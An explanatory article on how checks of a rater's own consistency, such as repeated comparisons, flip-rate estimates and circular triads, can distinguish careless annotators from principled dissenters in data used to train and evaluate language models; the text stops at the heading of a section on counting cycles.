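# Telling principled dissent from careless rating by a rater's own consistency

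## Careful dissenters, careless raters and why agreement with the majority confuses them

Within-rater consistency checks test whether a rater is paying attention, using only that rater's own answers and response times. They matter in artificial intelligence because developers train and test their systems on the judgments of many raters, who score a system's outputs or say which of two is better. A rater may disagree with most of the others because they hold a different view or because they click without reading. Developers want to keep the ratings that reflect a different view and discard the careless ones, but the standard checks count how often a rater agrees with other people, so they do not separate the two.

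A principled dissenter consistently disagrees with the majority because of their own view of the items. A careless rater's answers do not depend on the items' content. They may be random or follow a pattern, such as always choosing the output on the left. Whether checks on a rater's own consistency can remove careless raters without also removing consistent dissenters depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people behave.

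### How human comparisons train and test AI systems

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. After that training alone, it is prone to reproduce whatever the writing contains, including harmful speech, so developers add a stage that uses human judgment. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, often by majority. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any possible output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher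 scores. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the last two steps but still start from human preferences. The data usually consist of pairwise comparisons, which are judgments of which of two items is better.

Human judgments are also used to evaluate finished systems. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) imagine a company that wants a language model to flag comments that break its rules. The company asks a panel of raters to label a set of comments, compares the model with the panel's majority vote and finds 80% accuracy. This figure treats all errors alike, even though missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag is a worse mistake than missing one that 60% would flag. Where no objective truth exists, they recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores. In such cases, they treat every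 label as a valid judgment, free of noise. This approach appeals to anyone who wants minority views to count, but it makes rater quality more important, because a careless rater's labels are scored as real opinions and no majority vote filters them out.

Careless answers also harm training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, warns that noisy feedback can significantly hamper the final model. It describes two standard criteria for screening raters: agreement between different raters on the same example, and agreement between a rater and an expert. Both are norm-based indices, meaning they measure how far a rater's answers are from other people's. A within-rater signal uses only the rater's own answers or timings.

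### Screening by agreement

OpenAI screened raters by their agreement with its researchers for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model and forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the procedure in an appendix. The candidates were contractors from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and outputs, compared model outputs, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them on both tasks. Candidates also wrote sample answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers used their judgment to make the final selection, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and comparison tasks and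 6 out of 7 on the writing task.

Candidates in this case were compared with a handful of researchers rather than a majority of raters, but a careful candidate who disagreed with the researchers faced the same obstacle as a careless one. Whether that is a fault depends on what the raters were for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, which puts InstructGPT's raters mainly in the first role. Requiring high agreement makes sense there, because someone who carefully and reliably disagrees with the designers can't stand in for them. OpenAI acknowledged on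 its website that its procedure did not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

Requiring raters to agree defeats its own purpose when the developer wants to know what a population prefers. Coyne argues that agreement is a suitable test when a question has one right answer, whether that answer depends on the facts or on what the designers want, but not when raters are supposed to represent a range of views, because they shouldn't be expected to converge. Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with Anthropic's work of the same year, in which the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them on agreement, though they banned a few people whose data were very poor. A developer who does this still has to find careless raters, but without using agreement, the usual method.

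The practice of treating disagreement as error extends beyond one company's hiring test. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that the people who build machine learning datasets have usually assumed that every item has one right label, and have combined raters' answers to remove disagreement as if it were noise. Statistical models that estimate how reliable each rater is often rest on the same assumption. *NUTMEG* (2025) notes that these models risk leaving out valid labels from minority groups because they take consensus as correct. The reasoning is circular. A minority rater who departs from the consensus is given a low competence estimate, which then justifies giving that rater's labels less weight in the consensus.

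*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 study by Kapania and colleagues, which found that machine-learning practitioners "were unable to distinguish minority opinions from 'noise'" that departed from the instructions, and that some attributed disagreement to poor work or poor work ethics. The paper traces part of the confusion to the word "bias". A rater whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may be neither prejudiced nor wrong. A rater from the community that a comment insults may understand it better than the rest of the panel, in which case the average needs correcting.

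Some evidence suggests that disagreement among raters is more often opinion than noise, though it doesn't settle the question. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), the researchers randomly drew 100 posts on which raters had disagreed from two existing datasets, and asked whether the minority's label was a valid point of view or noise. An expert judged each post by hand, and the language model GPT-3.5 judged them separately. The researchers concluded that most of the disagreements were valid. But this procedure tests whether a label is defensible, and a person who clicks at random will choose a defensible label fairly often, so it cannot show that the rater read the post.

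The other piece of evidence is agreement within groups. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposal for documenting how raters produced a dataset, includes an example in which overall agreement about tweets was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Yet within many demographic groups, raters agreed well with one another while differing from the majority. Random clicking is unlikely to produce that pattern, because people who click at random agree with one another only by chance. The analysis was preliminary, and it helps only dissenters who belong to a group that was measured. Fleisig and colleagues report that demographic factors often predict disagreement poorly. A demographic analysis would not help a dissenter whose view depends more on how he uses social media than on his age or sex.

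Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem either, because some labels are errors. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) object to the view that in subjective tasks no answer is less valid than another, because every set of labels contains some noise from inattention, unclear instructions and mistakes. They sort tasks by how much the answer depends on the person. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error. Raters deciding whether a sentence is sexist draw on their background and beliefs, which makes their disagreement worth recording. Kraus and Kroll also repeat a warning about pursuing agreement for its own sake. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted raters to classify violence on television, and they achieved high agreement with a scheme that put *America's Funniest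 Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Subjective tasks still need quality checks that do not use agreement. Fleisig and colleagues think that methods for preserving disagreement will see limited use until such checks exist. They mention control items so clear-cut that no reasonable person could dispute the answer, though somebody must then decide what counts as beyond dispute. Another option is to examine each rater separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites the content analysis theorist Krippendorff's distinction between random variation and systematic disagreement, and mentions earlier work that estimated each rater's consistency to separate stable opinions from noise. A person with a view should give much the same answer when asked the same question again.

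### Four raters and a model of choice

We can make the idea precise with four imaginary raters. The careful majority rater reads both outputs and usually prefers the one that most people prefer. The careful dissenter reads just as closely but usually prefers the other. The random clicker picks either output with equal chance, without reading them. The fixed responder follows one rule that ignores the content, here always choosing the output on the left.

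Suppose most raters prefer output A to output B. Each time a rater sees the pair, they pick A with some probability p, independently of their earlier picks. Even careful raters sometimes misread, hesitate over a close call or press the wrong key, so their p is not exactly 0 or 1. Let p be 0.9 for the careful majority rater and 0.1 for the careful dissenter. Both then have the same flip rate, ε = 0.1, the probability that the recorded answer is the opposite of the one the rater usually gives.

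Now show the same pair twice. The rater gives matching answers by picking A both times, with probability p × p, or B both times, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Self-agreement, the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer both times, therefore has the expected value

p² + (1 − p)².

This is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for the careful majority rater and 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 for the careful dissenter.

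| Rater | Chance of picking the majority's choice | Expected self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Careful majority rater | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Careful dissenter | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Random clicker | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Fixed responder | 0.5 over many pairs, if the majority's choice is on the left half the time | 1.00, if the repeat keeps both outputs in place |

Ranking raters by agreement with the majority puts the careful dissenter at the bottom, below the random clicker. On the comparisons where the dissenter's view differs, the random clicker agrees with the majority five times as often as the dissenter does. Ranking by self-agreement places the two careful raters equally, with the random clicker well below them. It also places the fixed responder first, which is the method's most obvious flaw.

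The two careful raters would have equal self-agreement whatever the value of p, not just at 0.9, because swapping p for 1 − p only reverses the order of the terms in p² + (1 − p)². This is true of actual records as well as averages. If every one of a rater's answers is reversed, the pairs of repeats that matched still match and those that differed still differ. Self-agreement therefore does not depend on which side a rater takes, and a rater in the minority scores as well as one in the majority if their view is equally firm.

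Real dissenters seldom oppose the majority on everything. Suppose a careful rater shares the majority's view on most comparisons, opposes it on a fraction d of them, and has a flip rate of 0.1 throughout. This rater's overall agreement with the majority is 0.9 − 0.8d, which falls below 75%, the figure in InstructGPT's soft cutoff, once d passes 0.1875, or nearly one comparison in five. Now suppose a second rater shares all the majority's views and has the same flip rate when attentive, but sometimes loses attention and answers at random, as if by coin toss. If this happens on a fraction 0.375 of the answers, the second rater also agrees with the majority 75% of the time, and an agreement check can't distinguish the two. But the careful rater's self-agreement is 0.82, while the inattentive rater's is about 0.63 if the lapses occur independently each time a comparison is shown.

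Because of this symmetry, repeated answers cannot distinguish a principled dissenter from a rater who has misread the instructions and believes the task is to pick the worse output. Both have p = 0.1 where the majority has 0.9, and both have a self-agreement of 0.82. To tell them apart, somebody would have to ask the raters what they meant.

Low self-agreement doesn't prove carelessness either. A careful rater who finds two outputs nearly equal may have p = 0.6, which gives a self-agreement, p² + (1 − p)², of 0.52, hardly better than the random clicker's 0.50. Resnick and colleagues define label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgment. By that definition, the near-tie involves no noise if the judgment itself wavers. Self-agreement measures how firm an answer is, which depends on both the rater and the pair of outputs, so raters can be compared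 fairly only on pairs of similar difficulty.

### What repeated answers identify in a population

If self-agreement does not depend on which side a rater takes, combining it with disagreement between raters should show how much of that disagreement is real. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a result of this kind. They begin with the data developers most often have, anonymous forced choices. Suppose half the answers to some comparison are A and half are B. Every rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference and the interface may be forcing everyone to pick. All three situations produce identical anonymous data, so no test on such data can reliably tell any two of them apart, however large the sample. In at least one of the two situations, the test will be wrong at least half the time.

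Repeated answers from the same rater separate the firmly divided population from the other two. Coding each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1 gives a rater who picks A with probability p a mean answer of 2p − 1, which is +0.8 for the careful majority rater, −0.8 for the careful dissenter and 0 for the random clicker. The product of any two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − their average product) / 2.

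For answers from two different raters, picked independently, the average product is the square of the population's overall mean. For two answers from the same rater, it is the average of the squares of the raters' individual means. The average of some squares exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance, which measures how widely the raters' means are spread. Saravanan and colleagues write this variance as τ and call it persistent disagreement. Subtracting the two probabilities gives

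(disagreement between different raters) − (disagreement within the same rater) = τ / 2.

Two populations illustrate the identity. In the divided population, 80% of raters pick A with probability 0.9 and 20% pick it with probability 0.1. In the uniform population, every rater picks A with probability 0.74. The overall share of A is 74% in both, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Two different raters therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38.5%, in both. A developer who collects only one answer per person cannot tell the two populations apart.

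Asking each rater twice distinguishes the two populations. In the divided population everyone has a flip rate of 0.1, so a rater's two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In the uniform population they differ 38.5% of the time, as often as answers from two different raters. The gap between disagreement across raters and disagreement within a rater is 20.5 percentage points in the divided population, which makes τ about 0.41. Calculating τ directly as the variance of the raters' mean answers, which are +0.8 for four-fifths of them and −0.8 for the rest, gives the same result, 0.64 − 0.48² = 0.4096. In the uniform population both the gap and τ are zero. The populations call for different treatment because a majority vote averages out wavering that everyone shares in the uniform population, but overrules a fifth of the raters in the divided one, who would usually give the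 same answer if asked again.

The result rests on assumptions that a developer would need to check. Each rater's disposition toward the comparison must stay the same between the first showing and the second. Given that disposition, the two answers must be independent. The people who answer twice must come from the same population as the people who answer once. And a rater who has no preference but is forced to choose must be equally likely to pick either option.

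Independence looks the most fragile of these, because raters can remember their earlier answers. Suppose that 53% of the second answers in the uniform population repeat the first from memory. Disagreement within a rater then drops from 38.5% to 18%, and the uniform population looks exactly like the divided one. But a dissenter who grows tired or reconsiders between showings adds to disagreement within raters, so the estimate understates real differences of view.

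The fair coin matters because undecided people might instead lean toward the output on the left. If they do, and some people are undecided more often than others, then part of the measured variance reflects indecision rather than preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the size of this lean is unknown, even the balance of genuine preferences for A over B can't be recovered from anonymous answers.

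Repeats also can't distinguish a careful rater who thinks two outputs are equally good, but must choose one, from a rater who clicks at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated forced choices cannot separate a population of undecided raters from a population of noisy ones, but that an option to abstain can. In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per comparison and between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, repeats alone identified the comparisons with persistent disagreement but confused indecision with noise. Only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three conditions. Because the simulated raters were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the results confirm the mathematics and give a rough idea of sample sizes, but they don't show whether paid raters behave that way. Still, a "no preference" button is easy to add to a rating task, and without one, a check on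 self-agreement will count some honest indecision as carelessness.

Persistent disagreement includes more than principled dissent. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ may reflect enduring values, but may equally reflect a different reading of the task or a different scoring rubric. It can also reflect raters who always click the same side. Suppose that A always appears on the left, that 74% of raters always click left and that the other 26% always click right. Different raters disagree 38.5% of the time, as before, but no rater ever disagrees with himself, so the whole 38.5% counts as persistent and τ comes to about 0.77. By this measure, a population in which nobody reads anything has almost twice as much persistent disagreement as the one with a real dissenting minority.

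The theorem thus separates lasting differences between people from noise, but only across a population and for one comparison at a time. It doesn't show that any particular rater is principled. It averages over raters, whereas deciding whether to keep or dismiss someone requires an average over that person's answers to many comparisons, and a handful of repeats gives only a rough estimate of that average. Even a perfect estimate of 0.82 would fit the careful dissenter, the careful majority rater and the person who misread the instructions equally well.

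## Asking the same comparison twice

Repeating some comparisons is an easy way to check a rater's self-agreement, but the results depend heavily on which pairs are repeated, how soon, and which side of the screen each output appears on.

### Swapping sides

Swapping the positions of the two outputs on the repeat exposes a rater who always clicks left. The same click now selects the other output, so self-agreement falls from 1 to 0. A random clicker's expected self-agreement stays at 0.5, and the chance of them contradicting themselves on all of ten repeats is only about one in a thousand. A score near zero therefore suggests that the rater is choosing by side.

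The number of comparisons between the two showings should also vary between odd and even. A rater who simply alternates between left and right clicks the opposite side after an odd number of steps. Because the second showing swaps the sides, that rater picks the same option both times and appears perfectly consistent.

The most detailed evidence on swapping comes from political science. In a conjoint experiment, raters choose between two profiles, such as candidates or immigrants, with randomly assigned features. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, recommend repeating the first comparison at the end of the survey with the profiles swapped. In three of their surveys, they decided at random whether the repeat would swap sides. Self-agreement was between 83% and 89% in every condition, and swapping made only a small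 difference. Their appendix reports slightly higher scores without the swap, but a footnote in the article gives the opposite direction for two of the three surveys. Swapping therefore has little effect on how often careful raters agree with themselves.

If the repeat swaps the positions of the two outputs, a careful rater who breaks ties by choosing the output on the left will contradict himself on every near-tie. He will score as less consistent on those pairs than someone clicking at random. A "no preference" button prevents this.

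Swapping the order also doesn't help detect careless rating when the judgment should be the same either way. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight raters to score how similar two chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rater saw three pairs again, reversed and at least 12 items later. Raters gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and their scores never changed by more than one point. But two responses are equally similar in either order, so a rater who always chose 3 would have given the same score every time.

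The same study contains a hint of stable disagreement. The raters agreed with one another least about meaning, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is complete agreement), against 0.61 for form, yet they repeated their own scores most often on meaning. People with settled differences of view would produce that pattern, but the difference in repeated scores was only one to three cases in 24 and could easily be luck. Three repeats are also too few to judge an individual rater, because someone choosing points at random would land within one point of their first score on all three about 14% of the time.

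### How long to wait

Raters may remember what they chose, so the interval before a comparison is repeated matters. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the literature for guidance on the interval and found little. Of the more than 80,000 papers on language processing in the Association for Computational Linguistics archive, only 56 reported self-agreement. Over half of those concerned machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the interval. Most of the rest repeated items within the same session, and the longest interval was a year. Many papers in the archive do not involve human judgments, so the percentage exaggerates the neglect, but 56 is still a small number for a field that relies on human labels. Where authors explained why they had collected repeats, they usually mentioned quality control or consistency. None suggested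 that a rater's inconsistency might itself be valid or informative.

Two of the 56 papers varied the time between the first and second ratings. In one, raters matched the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, raters became less consistent as the interval grew from a few minutes to a few days. Either forgetting or a change of mind would produce this decline, and the match rate alone doesn't show which happened.

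The right interval between repeats depends on their purpose. Memory makes answers look steadier than they are, which distorts an estimate of the flip rate. It does little harm when the aim is to catch random clickers, and may even help. Someone who never read a pair can't recognize it, so memory raises careful raters' scores and leaves the clicker's at 0.5. If a careful rater with p = 0.9 recalls half of their earlier answers, their expected self-agreement rises from 0.82 to 0.91, and a dissenter gains just as much. Repeats later in the same session therefore suit screening, while a wait of days or weeks gives a better idea of how settled a view is.

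Clayton and colleagues think that memory matters little even over a few minutes. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing a repeat. The researchers also asked 134 people to explain their answer to the repeated comparison and to say whether anything had given them second thoughts, and nobody mentioned having seen it before. But the researchers did not ask directly whether the pair looked familiar, so some people may have recognized it without saying so. Two distinctive chatbot answers may also be easier to remember than two tables of randomly assigned features.

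Repeating the first comparison can also mislead, because raters are still learning the task at that point and a changed answer may only mean that they now understand it better. If the rating session is long, a developer can avoid this by not repeating the first few comparisons.

### From self-agreement to a flip rate

The earlier formula for self-agreement, here called s, can be rewritten in terms of the flip rate:

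s = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

This quadratic equation has two solutions for ε, which add up to 1. Since the flip rate can't exceed 0.5, the smaller solution applies:

ε = (1 − √(2s − 1)) / 2.

Perfect self-agreement gives ε = 0, and s = 0.5 gives ε = 0.5. If s is below 0.5, the formula has no solution, and the rater has either been unlucky or is choosing by side. The formula assumes that answers are independent and that the flip rate is the same for every repeated pair. If the rate varies, the formula slightly understates the average.

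*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports repeated comparisons of chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. With s = 0.68, the square root of 2s − 1 is 0.6 and ε = 0.20, so an estimated one in five recorded choices goes against the rater's usual preference.

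The estimate of 0.20 is rough, since sampling error alone would allow a flip rate from about 0.12 to 0.31, and the true range is wider because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. It also probably overstates the reversals, because a participant who moved to "about the same", the middle of the rating scale, on the second showing counted as a mismatch without having reversed their preference. On the other hand, the paper doesn't mention swapping sides between showings, and if the sides stayed the same, any habit of favouring one side would have counted as consistency.

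Participants who had first said that one answer was "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases, or 73.9%. Those who had said "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29, or 58.6%. The corresponding flip rates are about 0.15 and 0.29. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance in a sample this small. The researchers responded by testing their preference-predicting model only on "much better" comparisons, which left 291 of the 673 in which a participant had preferred one answer. They used self-agreement to decide which comparisons to trust, not to judge the participants.

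*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also treats 73.9% as a benchmark for the model, which predicted 72.8% of the choices correctly. This comparison makes the model look closer to its limit than it is. A rater's two answers can differ because of a slip in either one, but a model that predicts the rater's usual preference is wrong only when the single recorded answer was a slip. A perfect model would therefore be right 1 − ε of the time, or about 85%.

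The study gives a rough idea of how often people make the same choice when they compare the same chatbot answers twice. It can't show whether dissenters do so less often than others, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and so had no majority to disagree with.

### How often careful raters repeat themselves

Clayton and colleagues have far more data. They reran eight published conjoint experiments with 3,289 people who passed an attention check. Each person made five choices in an experiment and then faced the first one again, with the sides swapped. Self-agreement averaged 77% and ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight experiments. Those two extremes imply flip rates of 0.16 and 0.11.

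These people were not unusually inconsistent. In another survey, Clayton and colleagues asked people both to choose between candidates and to answer ordinary questions about the policies and parties involved, then repeated everything a week later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time for the candidates and between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time for the ordinary questions. Weighing several features against one another makes answers less stable, and a rater comparing two chatbot responses has to weigh accuracy, tone and length in the same way.

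Abercrombie and colleagues found similar figures for labelling text. They took 50 items from each of four existing datasets, picking items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and asked people to label them twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Thirty people started and 16 completed everything. Those 16 repeated their own labels 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. All had perfect approval records on Prolific, the site where the researchers recruited them.

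The sixteen were also similarly consistent. The least consistent repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 200 items each, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if everyone had the same underlying consistency. A screening test would therefore have had little difference in consistency to detect, perhaps because the less careful people were among the 14 who dropped out.

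Low self-agreement and failed attention checks overlap only partly. In an early survey that repeated comparisons a week apart, Clayton and colleagues found self-agreement of 81% among the 129 people who passed the attention check and 69% among the 76 who failed. In a later survey, only 25 people failed, and they were less consistent than the others on one repeated comparison (72% against 81%) but more consistent on the other two (84% against about 80%). The overlap may be partial because people can miss a check through a brief lapse and change an answer because the choice is hard.

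### How many repeats it takes to judge one rater

Clayton and colleagues need only one repeat per person because they want an average over thousands of people. But one repeat is almost useless for judging an individual, since someone clicking at random passes half the time. With n repeats, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, so a developer can calculate the error rates of any cut-off in advance.

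With ten repeats, a test that flags anyone with six or fewer matches will flag a random clicker 83% of the time and a careful rater with p = 0.9 only 9% of the time. With 20 repeats and a threshold of 13 or fewer matches, it flags 94% of random clickers and 5% of these careful raters. The calculation treats each repeat as independent and equally difficult.

| | 10 repeats, flag at 6 or fewer matches | 20 repeats, flag at 13 or fewer matches |
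|---|---|---|
| Random clicker (self-agreement 0.50) | 83% flagged | 94% flagged |
| Careful rater, p = 0.9 (self-agreement 0.82) | 9% flagged | 5% flagged |
| Rater at the conjoint average (self-agreement 0.77) | 18% flagged | 16% flagged |
| Careful rater, p = 0.7 (self-agreement 0.58) | 67% flagged | 80% flagged |

A careful rater with p = 0.7 has a clear leaning, yet the ten-repeat test flags two-thirds of such raters. Doubling the number of repeats flags even more of them, because the new cut-off of 13 is above the 11 or 12 matches they can expect. Flagging only raters with 11 or fewer matches out of 20 still flags 48% of them and misses a quarter of the random clickers. The careful raters' self-agreement of 0.58 is too close to the random clickers' 0.50. Separating the two groups as well as ten repeats separate 0.82 from 0.50 would take roughly 200 repeats, more than most rating jobs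 could include. How many of the flagged raters are careless also depends on how common carelessness is.

This matters for dissenters because of how developers tend to choose test items. The natural choice is a pair that seems clear, which in practice means a pair on which most raters agree. Imagine two answers to a worried patient, one brief and blunt, the other long and reassuring. Most raters strongly prefer the reassuring answer and would choose it nine times in ten. A dissenter who values brevity, but sees the appeal of reassurance, might choose the blunt answer seven times in ten. If the test consists of such pairs, it flags 9% of the careful majority and 67% of the careful dissenters. (Whether raters do repeat minority answers less often is an empirical question, taken up below with response times.)

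A developer can avoid this by choosing the repeats separately for each rater, from the comparisons in which that rater said one output was much better. The dissenter then answers again on pairs they find clear. The change doesn't help random clickers, because their "much better" answers are as random as their others. On a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, someone who picks points evenly at random would choose the same side again only 40% of the time, and the ten-repeat test would catch 95% of such people.

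Repeating only comparisons where a rater expressed a strong preference might spare many careful raters from being flagged. At the self-agreement rates reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten-repeat test would flag 65% of careful raters if it used "slightly better" answers and 25% if it used "much better" ones. Both figures are uncertain because the study had only ten people, and 25% is still high. Some raters rarely call anything much better, so the developer may have to use the strongest preferences each rater did express. A rater who works out that strong preferences get rechecked can also avoid expressing them.

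Even a well-chosen set of repeats may flag some groups more often than others. In a survey about choosing news articles, Clayton and colleagues found self-agreement of 63% to 66% among people aged 18 to 24 and 86% to 87% among those aged 55 or over, depending on the sample. Women were more consistent than men. If every young person had a self-agreement of 65% and every older person 86.5%, the ten-repeat test would flag about half of the young people and 4% of the older ones. Some of that gap may come from real inattention, but a developer who removed everyone flagged would also remove much of the data on what young people in particular think.

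### What a changed answer can mean

Political scientists have argued for decades about why people change their answers. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans about public issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 13 in 20 took the same side of an issue in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well four years apart than two years apart. On a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on that question and that the rest, having no real opinion, answered as if by coin toss.

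In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews and attributed the instability in people's answers to vague questions. In his model, each person has a fairly stable opinion, but a vague question measures it with error. After he corrected for that error, the opinions appeared highly stable. He also found that the errors had little to do with people's education or political interest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that instability comes from ignorance.

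The dispute was difficult to settle partly because the two explanations predict nearly the same answers. Suppose 65% of people repeat their answer when asked twice. In a simplified version of Converse's account, 30% of people are perfectly firm and 70% toss a coin. In a simplified version of Achen's, everyone has an opinion but gives the opposite answer about 23% of the time. Asking a third time doesn't help, because both accounts predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. After a fourth asking, the share is 38.8% under Converse's account and 36.1% under Achen's, a difference that would take a large survey to detect.

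Clayton and colleagues provide newer evidence on whether instability lies in the person or the question. In their survey about news articles, the kinds of people who agreed with themselves more often in one sample also tended to do so in a separate sample (correlation 0.85). Differences between pairs of articles hardly carried over (correlation 0.23, not statistically significant). That favours Converse, since the instability varies with the person. But ordinary survey questions produced much steadier answers than choices between candidates did, which favours Achen.

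Close calls may lower self-agreement even though particular pairs have only a weak effect on it. A pair that one person finds close may be easy for another, and averaging over all raters would hide these differences. If so, no list of "clear" items will suit every rater, which is another reason to rely on each rater's own stated strength of preference.

A third possibility is that people hold mixed views. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people hold several, often conflicting, considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater who values both candour and kindness might sincerely prefer the blunt answer on Monday and the gentle one on Thursday. Clayton and colleagues discuss a similar model called probability matching, in which a person who leans 60% toward one option chooses it 60% of the time. It leads to the same formula for self-agreement as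 random slips, so repeated comparisons can't be used to distinguish mixed views from carelessness.

A rater can answer the same comparison differently the second time without being careless. They may have read every word but have no opinion, have misread a vague question, have learned more about the task, or have changed their mind. Dismissing the rater won't fix a vague question, which needs rewriting, or give raters with no opinion the way to abstain that they need.

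Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort such cases by combining self-agreement with agreement between raters. If raters disagree with one another but repeat their own labels, the scheme classes the item as subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labels are poor. To test the scheme, two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts seldom agreed beyond chance on two of the four tasks, and the labels they settled on were not significantly related to either kind of agreement. The study was small and the expert labels were unreliable, so the scheme may still be right, but it has no empirical support yet.

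### Correcting for flips without removing raters

Once a developer has an estimated flip rate, there is an alternative to dismissing anyone. Suppose a share π of raters usually prefer output A. The share who actually choose A on a given occasion is π(1 − ε) + (1 − π)ε, so

π = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Clayton and colleagues use this correction for conjoint surveys. In the divided population described earlier, 74% of answers favoured A and the flip rate was 0.1. The formula gives 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, which matches the 80% of raters who usually prefer A. Random flips pull every result toward an even split, and the correction undoes this without dropping any raters.

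When two groups have different flip rates, the correction can change how they compare. Across 4,422 differences between groups in the eight experiments, it enlarged about 82%, shrank about 12% and reversed about 5%. In one survey on climate migration, Republicans had appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed. An apparent difference in views between two groups may therefore partly reflect a difference in how consistently they answer.

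Mitchell Gordon and colleagues applied the same idea to machine learning in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). They define a rater's stable label for an item as the one the rater would give most often if asked many times. Their method uses self-agreement to estimate how often recorded labels differ from stable ones, and removes that noise from each item's labels. It then scores a system's predictions against each rater's estimated stable label instead of the majority's label. For a system that detects toxic comments, the usual score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. This score is the chance that the system ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Much of the system's apparent success had depended on treating minority labels as mistakes, but many of those labels remained after the noise was removed.

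Such methods estimate how many raters hold a view more reliably than they identify which raters hold it. In the divided population, 26% of answers favour B. Raters who usually prefer B account for 18 percentage points, and slips by the majority account for the other 8. A single vote for B therefore reflects a stable preference 69% of the time, and a second vote for B by the same rater raises that to 95%. Repeats matter more when a view is rarer. If only 5% of raters usually preferred B, two-thirds of single votes for B would be slips, and a rule that assigned each rater the most probable stable label would change all single votes for B to A, including the genuine ones.

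The correction also assumes that flips are unrelated to preferences. Suppose 20% of raters usually prefer B but find the choice close, so their flip rate is 0.3, while the majority's is 0.1. Then 22% of answers favour B, and the flip rate calculated from everybody's pooled repeats is about 0.13. The formula estimates the minority at 12% instead of 20%. Clayton and colleagues advise estimating the flip rate separately for any subgroup of interest. That works for groups defined by age or sex, but a developer can't estimate a separate rate for dissenters before finding out who they are.

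## Looking for cycles in a rater's comparisons

A rater can contradict themselves without seeing any comparison twice. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If they choose C over A instead, the three answers form a circular triad, and no ranking of the items fits all of them. In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting these triads to measure how consistently a person judges. Like self-agreement, the count uses only one rater's answers.

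### Counting the cycles

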